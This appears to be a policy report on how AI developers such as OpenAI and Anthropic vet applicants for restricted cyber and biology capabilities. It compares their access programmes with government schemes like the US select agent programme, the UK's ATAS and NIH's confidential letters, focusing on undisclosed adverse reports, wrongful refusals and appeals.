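# Using confidential adverse information to decide who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities

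## How AI developers decide who may use restricted capabilities

The largest AI developers reserve some of their models' capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, for people and organisations they have vetted. They grant this access through schemes called *access programmes*, which might, for instance, offer a model that will write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software). Applicants prove who they are and describe their work. Much of the evidence comes from the applicant, but some may come from a government, another company or an automated check, and the applicant may never see that evidence.

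In a hypothetical case, a small firm that tests other companies' networks for weaknesses applies for access, and its papers are in order. An intelligence agency then tells the developer, in confidence, that one of the firm's owners has passed hacking tools to a criminal group. The agency forbids the developer to show the firm the report or admit that it exists, so the *reviewer*, the person who decides on the application, cannot ask the owner about this serious allegation. The allegation may be true, or it may concern someone else with the same name or a lawful sale that the agency misread. The owner could perhaps correct such a mistake in five minutes, but does not know about the allegation.

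*Adverse information* is any report or record that counts against an applicant. An *undisclosed report* is adverse information whose content, source or existence the applicant does not learn. The *originator* is the agency, company or person that first made the report, who may not be the one who gave it to the developer. A *wrongful refusal* denies a capability to an applicant who would have used it legitimately. A *wrongful approval* grants access to an applicant who goes on to misuse the capability or pass it to someone who does.

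How much the report should change the reviewer's judgment depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all applicants who are dangerous. It also depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a dangerous applicant is to have a report of this kind than a harmless one. If 20 in every 100 dangerous applicants have such a report and 1 in every 100 harmless applicants do, the ratio is 20.

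Courts have dealt with secret evidence for much longer than AI developers have, and some of their terms apply here. A *gist* is a summary of the case against a person that is specific enough for them to answer but leaves out sources and sensitive detail. *Closed material* is evidence that a court or panel sees but the affected person does not. A *special advocate* is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the closed material and argues for that person, but usually cannot discuss it with them.

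### Why access depends on the user

Judging only the request, and not the person making it, works badly in cybersecurity because the capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing serious harm. Defenders often have to write an attack to learn how serious a flaw is, and attackers have to write one too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company used a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to look for flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It found two that an attacker could chain together to corrupt memory and break out of one of V8's protective compartments. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. The same output would have given an attacker a large part of an attack on Chrome's users, and the attacker's request could have been worded identically.

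One option is to block everyone. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models stop most cyber work. Such safeguards also block defenders, many of whom were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI measured the effect with an internal test of requests for exploit chains, authentication bypass and other advanced work. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. The figure was 2.0% with the lower tier of special access and 95.0% with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only the higher tier unlocks.

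Those percentages matter little for everyday security work, where the lower tier already removes an outer layer of blocking. For the hard requests, though, the reviewer's choice of tier determines whether a user gets almost full access or almost none.

The decision also has commercial consequences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. If a developer wrongly refuses access to a testing firm, that firm has to compete against rivals that have a tool it cannot buy.

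Developers can also grant partial access, letting an applicant receive a restricted model's output without being able to prompt it. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly and try to steer it, and that the risk is much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. In Anthropic's scanning product, the customer chooses a body of code, the restricted model searches it for flaws, and the customer receives a list of findings with suggested fixes but cannot communicate with the model. This may be nearly as good as full access for a hospital that wants its software repaired, but it is much less useful to a security-testing firm, whose job is to write attacks.

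### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research. According to a table in OpenAI's overview, published at the end of November 2026, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, requires its own additional approval.

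Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI acknowledges that some hold Red as an exception. An independent researcher therefore gets no relief from the restrictions on the newest general models, even with a clean record.

Individual applicants must first meet conditions that a machine can check. They must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme, hold an eligible paid plan and switch on a stricter set of login protections. They must also register at least one physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy off it. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Applicants can start identity verification only once their plan and account security are in order. The security key guards against a thief taking over the account of someone OpenAI has already vetted, but it does not show that the applicant is honest. OpenAI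 can withdraw approval from a user who lets the protections lapse.

Organisations follow a different sequence, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lays out:

1. The organisation fills in an intake form. The form, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, opens with the question whether the applicant is a government body or is working in direct support of one.
2. Persona, an outside verification company, contacts the organisation to confirm that the business is what it claims to be. This is a version of *know-your-customer checks* (KYC), the verification of a customer's identity, business and risk that banks have long carried out.
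3. OpenAI runs its own "internal eligibility and suitability checks".
4. OpenAI decides whether the organisation may have Blue, Red or both.
5. The organisation's administrators switch the access on for particular people or projects. An organisation with Red must enforce single sign-on, and by default may reach GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface only from internet addresses it has listed beforehand.

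Persona verifies, then, and OpenAI decides. A contract does not settle the matter either: OpenAI states that no purchase guarantees access.

Some grounds for refusal are easy to understand, such as being under 18. OpenAI's overview lists the rest in a single sentence: identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. An undisclosed report would presumably enter under risk considerations, and in the internal checks of step 3. OpenAI does not explain there what "risk considerations" covers or where the information comes from. Under the last criterion, a harmless applicant could be refused for being less useful to other defenders than someone else. Refused applicants have no way to tell whether this was the reason or whether they were considered dangerous.

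OpenAI's troubleshooting guide says that if an account remains ineligible, support staff "cannot override the decision" or "provide details about the checks behind the result". OpenAI offers some applicants another try at verification, without any guarantee. But if a user loses access because a security setting or a subscription has lapsed, OpenAI's notice identifies the requirement, and the user can fix the problem and reapply. For other eligibility or policy decisions, the guide refers the user to the instructions in the notice and does not say that OpenAI will give reasons.

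There are reasonable grounds for this reticence. An impostor who learns which check caught them can prepare for it next time, and a persuasive liar could target a support agent who had the power to overrule reviewers. But the same rule applies to people whom the check misjudges, and OpenAI's verification process has gone wrong at least once. In the same guide, OpenAI reports that it corrected a technical issue in that process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It wrote, "This was our error," and apologised. The users then had to verify themselves again and reapply under the current requirements, with no assurance of regaining access. OpenAI does not state in the guide how many accounts were affected.

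OpenAI could trace the fault in that episode because its own process caused it. It would find it much harder to detect a mistake in an agency's confidential report, and nobody would have asked the person the report is about, who is best placed to spot the mistake.

A case from outside Daybreak illustrates how knowing the accusation can help someone get a decision reversed. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about a wave of account bans, mentions a security researcher whose ordinary account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher did reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). The researcher, who knew the charge, got the account back eleven days later, and OpenAI apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. This is a single, second-hand case, and it concerns an account ban rather than a refusal by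 an access programme.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic developed its present scheme from two earlier ones. Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave a small group of organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. The original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security staff. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic launched an expanded programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The tiers and review targets below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

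| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
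| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

Everyone must first prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona runs these checks for Anthropic too, and keeps the documents on its own systems, where Anthropic can consult them when it needs to.

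An applicant for Red Team Access must also show that its business is attacking systems with permission. An established testing firm can show this with one item in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of software flaws) or accreditation from a recognised testing body. A smaller firm without such an item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and either a recent client reference or a redacted work document. Anthropic prefers links it can check itself and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

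This is the most concrete part of either company's published rules. A firm that fails here can often work out what was missing and get it. Our imaginary testing firm would pass, despite the intelligence report against its owner.

Organisations must also attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic in effect vets the organisation and leaves it to vet its own people, which makes sense for a programme that admits teams of up to 75. But a reviewer who received a confidential report about one tester would be assessing the whole company, and could not ask it to leave that tester off the list without hinting at the reason.

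For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth "in collaboration with the US government". The applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic does not specify on the page whether the government advises, supplies information or holds a veto. Among the tiers the two companies describe, this one seems the most likely to involve a report that the applicant may not see, because a government that takes part in the review may draw on confidential sources. This is an inference from the government's involvement, as Anthropic does not describe any such report.

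In October 2026 Anthropic gave a fuller account of why an organisation might not qualify than OpenAI does. The version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page from that month listed five factors:

- the nature of the work, since the programme exists for defence;
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the organisation is and what it does;
- the legal and regulatory environment in which the organisation operates, including the risk that capabilities leak elsewhere or that someone compels the organisation to hand over access;
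- who the work is ultimately for, with more caution where the customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies;
- the tier, because requirements rise with the level of access.

An applicant can do something about verification and can choose a lower tier, but has little control over the third and fourth factors. A company cannot change the laws of the country it operates in, and however well it behaves, a state could still compel it to provide access. These two factors also leave the most room for judgement and for outside information. By December the help page no longer listed the factors, so a firm that Anthropic rejected over compelled access, for example, would not have found that reason in the current rules.

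Approval is also conditional. An approval e-mail that one applicant posted, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the relaxed safeguards to the uses the applicant described and lets Anthropic revoke or narrow them if the activity goes beyond those uses. In October Anthropic claimed a broader power, writing that it may "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant", with no condition attached. In December it wrote that it may do so at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Read literally, the December wording requires Anthropic to have observed a violation on its service. An outside agency's allegation might not qualify, though "sole discretion" gives the user little basis for contesting a withdrawal.

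Anthropic requires enrolled users, except organisations with an exemption, to let it retain their data, and by default it has people review what its automated systems flag. Monitoring therefore continues after approval and produces adverse information beyond what the initial vetting found.

In July 2026, applicants whom Anthropic refused could appeal. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the earlier version of the same help page, had an "Appeals" section with a link to a form, and acknowledged, "We expect to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The later versions omit both the section and the sentence. Anthropic now promises to e-mail applicants a decision or a request for more information. Refused applicants keep any lower tier for which they qualified and may reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence or changed circumstances. Anthropic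 says it has a separate appeal form for people whose accounts it has banned, and a help form for those who cannot get through identity verification. The December page mentions no appeal against refusal by the programme itself.

An applicant rejected over a missing certificate can supply it by reapplying, which may be faster than an appeal. Reapplying does little for an applicant rejected because of an undisclosed report, who does not know what to answer and will be judged on the same report again. An appeal would help only if the person hearing it could reassess the report, and a form on a help page does not guarantee that.

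Outsiders cannot judge how often OpenAI or Anthropic wrongly refuses or approves an applicant. The companies' help pages for their access programmes give no refusal or error rates. Applicants post their approvals and rejections online, but those who post are not a fair sample, and the company may have been right to refuse a rejected applicant who sounds convincing. Wrongful approvals are even harder to count, because impostors who gain access have good reason to keep quiet.

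### Biology, and access through cloud companies

Approval for cybersecurity does not carry over to biology. Anthropic states that its safeguards in other fields, including research biology, still apply in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blog post about applying for access, George Liu reported that the company announced a separate Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the cyber one when it released Mythos 5.1. Both programmes offer a more permissive version of the model to vetted people whose legitimate work the ordinary safeguards obstruct. Customers can reach Anthropic's models through Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and OpenAI's Daybreak through Amazon's, but those who have satisfied their cloud provider still need the developer's approval.

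## Choosing the grounds for refusal: lessons from dual-use biology

A vetting office has to decide what counts as a reason to refuse someone before it weighs any report. OpenAI's published term, "risk considerations", leaves that almost entirely open. Governments that control access to dangerous pathogens have been more explicit, and their schemes draw on three approaches. The first is a fixed list of grounds, such as a serious criminal conviction, that bar a person automatically, without any assessment of whether that person is dangerous. The second is vouching, in which a university or company takes responsibility for the people it puts forward. The third is discretion, in which an official considers whatever information is available and decides.

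The choice of grounds largely determines how much an undisclosed report can affect a decision. In the example of the security-testing firm, an intelligence agency alleges that the owner passed hacking tools to criminals. Under a fixed list, the allegation would have no effect until it led to a charge or put the owner into another listed category. Under vouching, it would matter only if it reached whoever vouches for the owner, and a small firm has nobody above its owner to do that. Under discretion, the allegation alone could be enough to refuse access.

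### The select agent programme

American laboratories that want to work with anthrax, ricin or other listed agents must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people approved to handle the agents, according to the program's annual report for that year.

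Each of those people has gone through a security risk assessment by the FBI. Two of the bureau's analysts, Walker and Cassidy (2024), set out the steps in a slide presentation: the applicant sends in a form and fingerprints, and an analyst searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes the assessment as an electronic records check, so it can find only what somebody has already put on record. The analyst then compares the results with a list that Congress wrote. Under the U.S. Code, a "restricted person" is anyone who:

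- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- unlawfully uses a controlled drug;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has been "adjudicated as a mental defective" or committed to a mental institution;
- is a national of a country that the State Department has designated a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident;
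- acts for the government of such a country;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

Scientists can check themselves against this list before they apply, and an FBI analyst has little room to favour or punish anyone. But the rules are crude. The conviction rule depends on the longest sentence the crime could carry, not the one the court imposed, and it never expires, so a fraud conviction at 20 still bars a microbiologist at 60. A doctoral student from a designated country is barred even if she left because she opposed its government. Lists also omit grounds that their drafters overlook. Congress passed the first version in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and did not add membership of a terrorist organisation until 2004.

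In 2024 the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, and the programme granted 4,210 new approvals and renewals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used drugs, one had a disqualifying mental health ruling and one was under indictment. None fell under the categories for terrorism or hostile governments. The FBI had identified between 10 and 30 restricted persons a year since 2015. The list may do more than these small numbers show, because people who know that they are on it have no reason to apply and laboratories have no reason to put them forward. But the applicants whom the check catches seem to be mostly people with ordinary legal troubles.

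The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, which governs the programme, bars restricted persons from all access. It also uses a form of vouching, in which a laboratory may give access only to people it judges to have a legitimate need for it. The law adds a discretionary ground for refusing a person whom any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency "reasonably suspects" of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of being a foreign agent. In these cases the health secretary, in consultation with the attorney general, decides whether refusing or limiting access is appropriate. The regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, goes further and allows refusal whenever it is necessary to protect public health and safety.

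An undisclosed report about a person would be considered under the ground of suspicion. The annual report's breakdown covers only restricted persons and doesn't separately count people refused on suspicion. The best-documented part of the programme is therefore the part least like the AI developer's problem.

In slides from late 2008, early in the programme, the CDC explained that "significant derogatory information" about an applicant in the FBI's case files led to extra investigative effort. A developer that receives a one-line warning from an agency could likewise investigate further before deciding, though it would have far fewer means of doing so.

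### Seeking review when part of the case is secret

Under the eCFR's *Administrative review*, a person who is denied access or loses it has 180 days to appeal in writing to the health secretary, and must state the factual basis for the appeal. Someone whom the FBI has confused with a convicted person of the same name can do this fairly easily, but it is much harder for someone refused on suspicion, because the statute requires the secretary to notify the person of the refusal but does not mention giving the reason.

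During the appeal, the secretary may consider information *ex parte*, without showing it to the person, but only to the extent that disclosure could compromise national security or a law enforcement investigation. The secretary's decision is final within the government, but the person can then challenge it in court. The government may ask the judge to read documents in private, and must make a "sufficient showing" that this is warranted. If the judge decides that the person needs to see some of the material to respond, the court must let the government delete specified items or substitute a summary that the person can answer. The government can immediately appeal an order to disclose more.

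The law does provide for a gist, but a judge considers whether the person should have one only after they have lost the first decision, lost the internal appeal and brought a lawsuit. Most scientists would presumably have moved to other work by then.

Even so, appeals have corrected errors. The CDC's 2008 slides list 28,593 assessments since the programme began, 158 restricted persons and 51 appeals, of which they say "sustained 30, overturned 21". It is unclear whether "sustained" refers to the appeals or to the FBI's original findings, but on either reading at least 21 of the 51 people won. That is a high failure rate for a check against written categories, even considering that people with a good case are more likely to appeal. In 2024, four people appealed and all four lost. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credited the FBI with promptly finding and fixing weaknesses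 in its process, which may explain some of the change, although four cases are too few to tell.

If records checks against such plain criteria went wrong this often among those who appealed, confidential allegations about someone's associates are unlikely to be more accurate. And the people who won those appeals could usually work out which category the FBI had put them in.

### The anthrax letters: Ivins and Hatfill

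In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. After years of investigation, the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, as the sender (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *The Amerithrax Case*). Ivins killed himself in 2008, so no court ever tested the case against him.

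In 2009 a federal judge authorised an Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing another attack. The panel's nine members read his psychiatric records and published their findings in March 2011. They described a diagnosable mental illness and an obsession with a college sorority that had shaped much of his life. They attributed the attacks partly to a wish for revenge and for vindication of his work on the anthrax vaccine. The main finding for anyone designing a vetting process was that staff could have seen the information about his disqualifying behaviour, but nobody had pursued it. Good Morning America reported that it was "readily available in the medical record".

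Ivins also hid a good deal. Colleagues and neighbours knew him as a man who juggled and played the organ in church, and some people close to him continued to believe he was innocent. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, told The Washington Times (2011) that the panel had been "very impressed with his capacity to 'wall-off'". The panel's 14 recommendations included examining employees' medical records more closely, making consent to release those records a condition of a security clearance, and training background investigators to recognise warning signs.

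The panel's findings call for caution because it worked backwards from Ivins, whom investigators had already identified as the killer, and did not compare him with the many scientists who have had psychiatric treatment and harmed nobody. Without that comparison there is no likelihood ratio, because the signs in Ivins's file may be rare or fairly common among harmless laboratory workers. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that the panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant, and that the FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses. Saathoff said that no agency had reviewed or altered the report before the panel finished it. An article in The Hospitalist noted that ethical guidelines for psychologists advise against such dual roles, and warned that readers might take distasteful traits as proof of guilt.

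The panel claimed less than some of its readers did. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), it did not try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that such a profile exists. Its findings therefore do not support adding a diagnosis to a list of disqualifying conditions. They support a narrower and more laborious approach, in which someone with access to the file reads it and asks about specific conduct. Even then, scientists who expect an employer to read their medical records may avoid treatment.

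The fixed list would probably not have stopped Ivins. The mental health category requires a formal ruling or commitment, so telling a therapist troubling things is not enough. He kept working at the Army's institute for years after the FBI began its assessments in 2003.

Steven Hatfill's case shows the opposite error. Hatfill, a physician who had once worked at the same institute, became the public focus of the investigation in 2002, when Attorney General John Ashcroft called him a "person of interest" on television. A Justice Department official told Louisiana State University, which had just hired him, to stop using him on department-funded programmes, and the university dismissed him. The government never charged him. In 2008 it settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million without admitting liability, and it later confirmed that he was not involved in the letters.

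Nothing in the public case against Hatfill would have put him on the list of restricted persons either. But the law also covers people suspected of certain terrorist crimes, including an attack with a biological weapon. Had he applied for access in 2002, officials could have refused him solely because the FBI suspected him, while Ivins, whom the FBI then regarded as a helpful expert, would have passed. The country's best-resourced investigators suspected the wrong man for several years. This is only one case, and an exceptionally difficult one, but an AI developer would have had no way of knowing that they were wrong.

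The programme has since added a suitability assessment for staff with access to the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1. Of the 230 registered organisations, 119 hold these agents, and their laboratories assess their own staff. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lists a finding of unsuitability among the reasons for ending someone's access, and requires the laboratory to notify the government at once and give the reason. This leaves the judgement to people who see the scientist every day, but it still depends on their noticing problems and reporting them. The programme's confidential reporting lines, which are open to the public, have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015, and received one in 2024.

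### Britain's screening of foreign researchers

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) relies much more on discretion. It applies to certain foreign students and researchers who want to work at postgraduate level in sensitive fields of science and engineering, though nationals of some allied countries are exempt. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's privacy notice (FCDO, 2020), the scheme's purpose is counter-proliferation, which means preventing the spread of knowledge useful for weapons. Officials have since extended it to advanced conventional military technology.

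The University of Edinburgh's *How to apply for an Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) certificate* explains that applicants look up the subject code in their offer letter, fill in a form on the scheme's website and wait for a decision by e-mail. Without a certificate they cannot take up their place.

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office received 19,300 applications in 2017. A government spokesperson later put refusals at about 2%. At the 2017 volume that would be nearly 390 people a year, and officials have acknowledged that both applications and refusals rose after they widened the scheme in 2020 and 2021. The 2% rate is several times that of the select agent programme, though the two screen very different groups. Nobody can say how many refusals were wrongful, because there is no evidence of what refused students who went elsewhere would have done in Britain.

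A refused applicant can infer only that someone saw a proliferation risk. The scheme's stated purpose doesn't reveal whether that risk lay in the applicant's past, the research topic, a former university or a sponsor. The public learns little more. According to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary answers, a member of parliament asked how many Chinese applicants the scheme had approved and refused each year, and the government declined on national security grounds to release figures for any single country. Such figures might help a foreign state see what gets through, but withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials are judging individuals or just their nationality.

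Delay does some of the same damage as refusal. The Russell Group's *ATAS vetting scheme delays deterring talent and putting research projects at risk* (2023) reported that waiting times had risen sharply since 2021. Some applicants waited more than six months. The group, which represents leading British universities, said talented researchers were withdrawing from projects and businesses were pulling out investment. Laboratories also lose the applicants who give up, but the scheme does not count them as refusals.

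An applicant who hears nothing may not be able to tell whether security concerns are the cause. In June 2025, FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) warned that a technical fault was stopping some confirmation emails from reaching Gmail addresses. Edinburgh's guidance had listed Gmail among the services applicants should use.

### The NIH's letters to universities

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, used discretion less formally. Science's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023) describes how, from late 2018, the agency sent universities confidential e-mails asking them to investigate named staff members. Most often it alleged that a researcher had used part of a grant for work in China through an undisclosed affiliation.

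Hou's *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH* gave an early count of about 180 letters to more than 60 institutions. By June 2020 more than 50 scientists had resigned or lost their jobs, according to The Washington Times (2020). Science later reported that NIH had named 246 scientists at some 100 institutions, and that 103 of them (42%) lost their jobs. The great majority of those named were Asian. NIH funds more than 300,000 researchers, so it named fewer than one in a thousand, but the consequences for those scientists were severe.

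Science found that the university turned up nothing to support NIH's suspicions in only 14 of the 246 cases, so by one measure the letters were 94% accurate. However, the universities mostly confirmed that researchers had failed to declare foreign posts or money. That is a real breach, and someone who conceals an employer from a funder may conceal other things, but it falls far short of showing that the person stole research or meant harm. Most of the work at issue was basic science or early-stage medical research, which scientists normally publish.

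The meaning of the disclosure rules also changed while researchers were subject to them. Science notes that universities had for decades praised their Chinese-born staff for collaborating with colleagues in China. When NIH began writing to the universities, they treated those ties as a liability. A researcher who had mentioned a visiting post in a newsletter but left it off a grant form may not have considered it a secret. An AI developer could easily make a similar change by welcoming foreign clients for years and then treating them as a warning sign. This is a good reason to publish a ground for refusal before applying it to anyone.

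The arrangement also made it harder for institutions to judge for themselves, as they were supposed to. NIH sent its suspicions to institutions that depended on it for money, but did not order the dismissals. The university then had to choose between defending one professor and protecting its relationship with its main funder. An AI developer that hears from a government agency is in much the same position if that government is also its customer or regulator, even though the decision is formally the developer's.

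### Carrying these models over to biological AI

Vouching is the approach most favoured in proposals for biological AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) mentioned, among many items that developers might report on, know-your-customer checks on people seeking capabilities such as the design of novel pathogens. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) give the fullest proposal in *Know Your Scientist*. They start from the difficulty of telling whether a protein design is dangerous. Software can recognise a sequence that resembles a known pathogen, but it may miss a new design with the same effect. They therefore propose judging the user as well as the output, using a method borrowed from banks' defences against money laundering.

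The scheme has three tiers. To pass the first, a scientist applies through a university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are and vouches for the project. The host, meaning whoever runs the AI tool, keeps a list of institutions it trusts and a short fixed list of those it bars: people and organisations under US sanctions, designated terrorist groups, companies on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist and anyone convicted under the biological weapons laws. In the second tier, software screens what the tool produces. A user who is developing an influenza vaccine might trigger an alert by generating something that resembles a viral protein, and a human reviewer would let the work continue. The reviewer would look more closely if the same output came from someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes. The third tier tracks each user's behaviour over time, and only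 a human may suspend or revoke access.

People without an institution are the most exposed to wrongful refusal here. Feldman and colleagues allow a university to sponsor an outsider, but the university gains little by agreeing, and its own standing suffers if the outsider misbehaves. They also suggest that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is "an additional signal of perceived risk". This seems to be a mistake. A university may decline because its lawyers are cautious or because nobody there knows the applicant, and the host would then be treating caution or unfamiliarity as adverse information. Researchers outside the US could have trouble too, since two of the suggested marks of a trustworthy institution are a biosafety committee and US-style federal oversight of its funding.

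The scheme would also spread one host's mistakes to the others, because hosts would share a registry of users whose access they had revoked. The registry would keep a banned user from moving to a competitor. That makes sense for someone who misused a tool, but every other host would also turn away a person whom one had misjudged. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to whoever adopts the framework.

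As for wrongful approval, they concede that a state could set up a front institution and that a malicious insider with a genuine post is hard to detect. Ivins had an excellent institutional affiliation, and his employer would have vouched for him.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting the data used to train biological models. Some evidence suggests this could work. When some members of the group trained Evo 2, a genome model, on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus could evade immunity. The paper sorts newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls at each level.

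| Level | Data it covers | Control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the specific use |
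| BDL-4 | Variants with enhanced traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening of the person beforehand |

Most scientists would never meet a reviewer under this plan, because the strictness of the controls depends on the data. For those who do, Bloomfield and colleagues want protections that the developers' programmes mostly lack: objective rules, a guaranteed time limit and an appeal to a neutral arbiter. They cite the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, some scientists have found them arbitrary, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues think the arbiter should be neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons.

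Bloomfield and colleagues do not say what the BDL-4 screening would look for, although this part of vetting depends on the answer. Some of the proposed monitoring would also affect some scientists more than others. Anomaly detection might flag a login from an unexpected country or a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves a job, but scientists often travel and change jobs. Recognising people by how they type takes months of data, which a newcomer cannot supply. Small laboratories might be unable to afford the secure computing that the upper levels require, so they ask Congress to pay for a shared facility.

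The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, has promoted "managed access" to biological AI tools, in which developers match the checks on users to the risk of the tool. This spares people who need only low-risk tools from strict checks. It does less for legitimate users of high-risk tools who lack the usual credentials.

All of these schemes assume that somebody controls the tool or the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another study it cites, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than three-fifths of those were fully open source. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries. A refused applicant may therefore be able to download something comparable, which reduces both the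 harm of refusing a harmless applicant and the benefit of refusing a dangerous one. Both effects are smaller when the restricted tool is much better than the open ones.

Companies that make DNA to order offer another point of control, since someone has to turn a dangerous design into physical material before it can hurt anyone. Under a 2024 federal framework, as Feldman and colleagues describe it, these companies screen orders against databases of worrying sequences and verify who the customer is. The framework used research funding to steer federally funded scientists towards companies that complied, and an executive order of May 2025 called for its revision. Combining these checks is easier on unusual customers than relying on vouching alone. A hobbyist who orders a harmless gene passes the sequence check, and the company has little reason to ask more than who they are. An unaffiliated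 scientist or a new start-up has more difficulty when ordering a sequence that has a legitimate use but resembles part of a pathogen. A university laboratory could point to its biosafety committee, but the start-up may have only its own word and what looks like a home address.

Feldman and colleagues respond to the worry about independent researchers by arguing that few of them need such tools. A biological design is of little use without a laboratory to test it in, and people with laboratories usually belong to institutions. That is a fair point about biology, but it does not apply to cybersecurity, where one person with a laptop can find a serious flaw and report it. An access programme for cyber capabilities that copied the vouching model would turn away many more legitimate applicants, and OpenAI's rule that individuals can normally apply only for the lower tier is already a step in that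 direction.

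## Collecting adverse reports and checking their reliability

After a vetting office chooses its grounds for refusal, it has to find out whether an applicant meets them. It can look up some of the evidence, and its own systems produce more. The rest comes from outsiders, who may not explain how they know what they claim.

### Kinds of report

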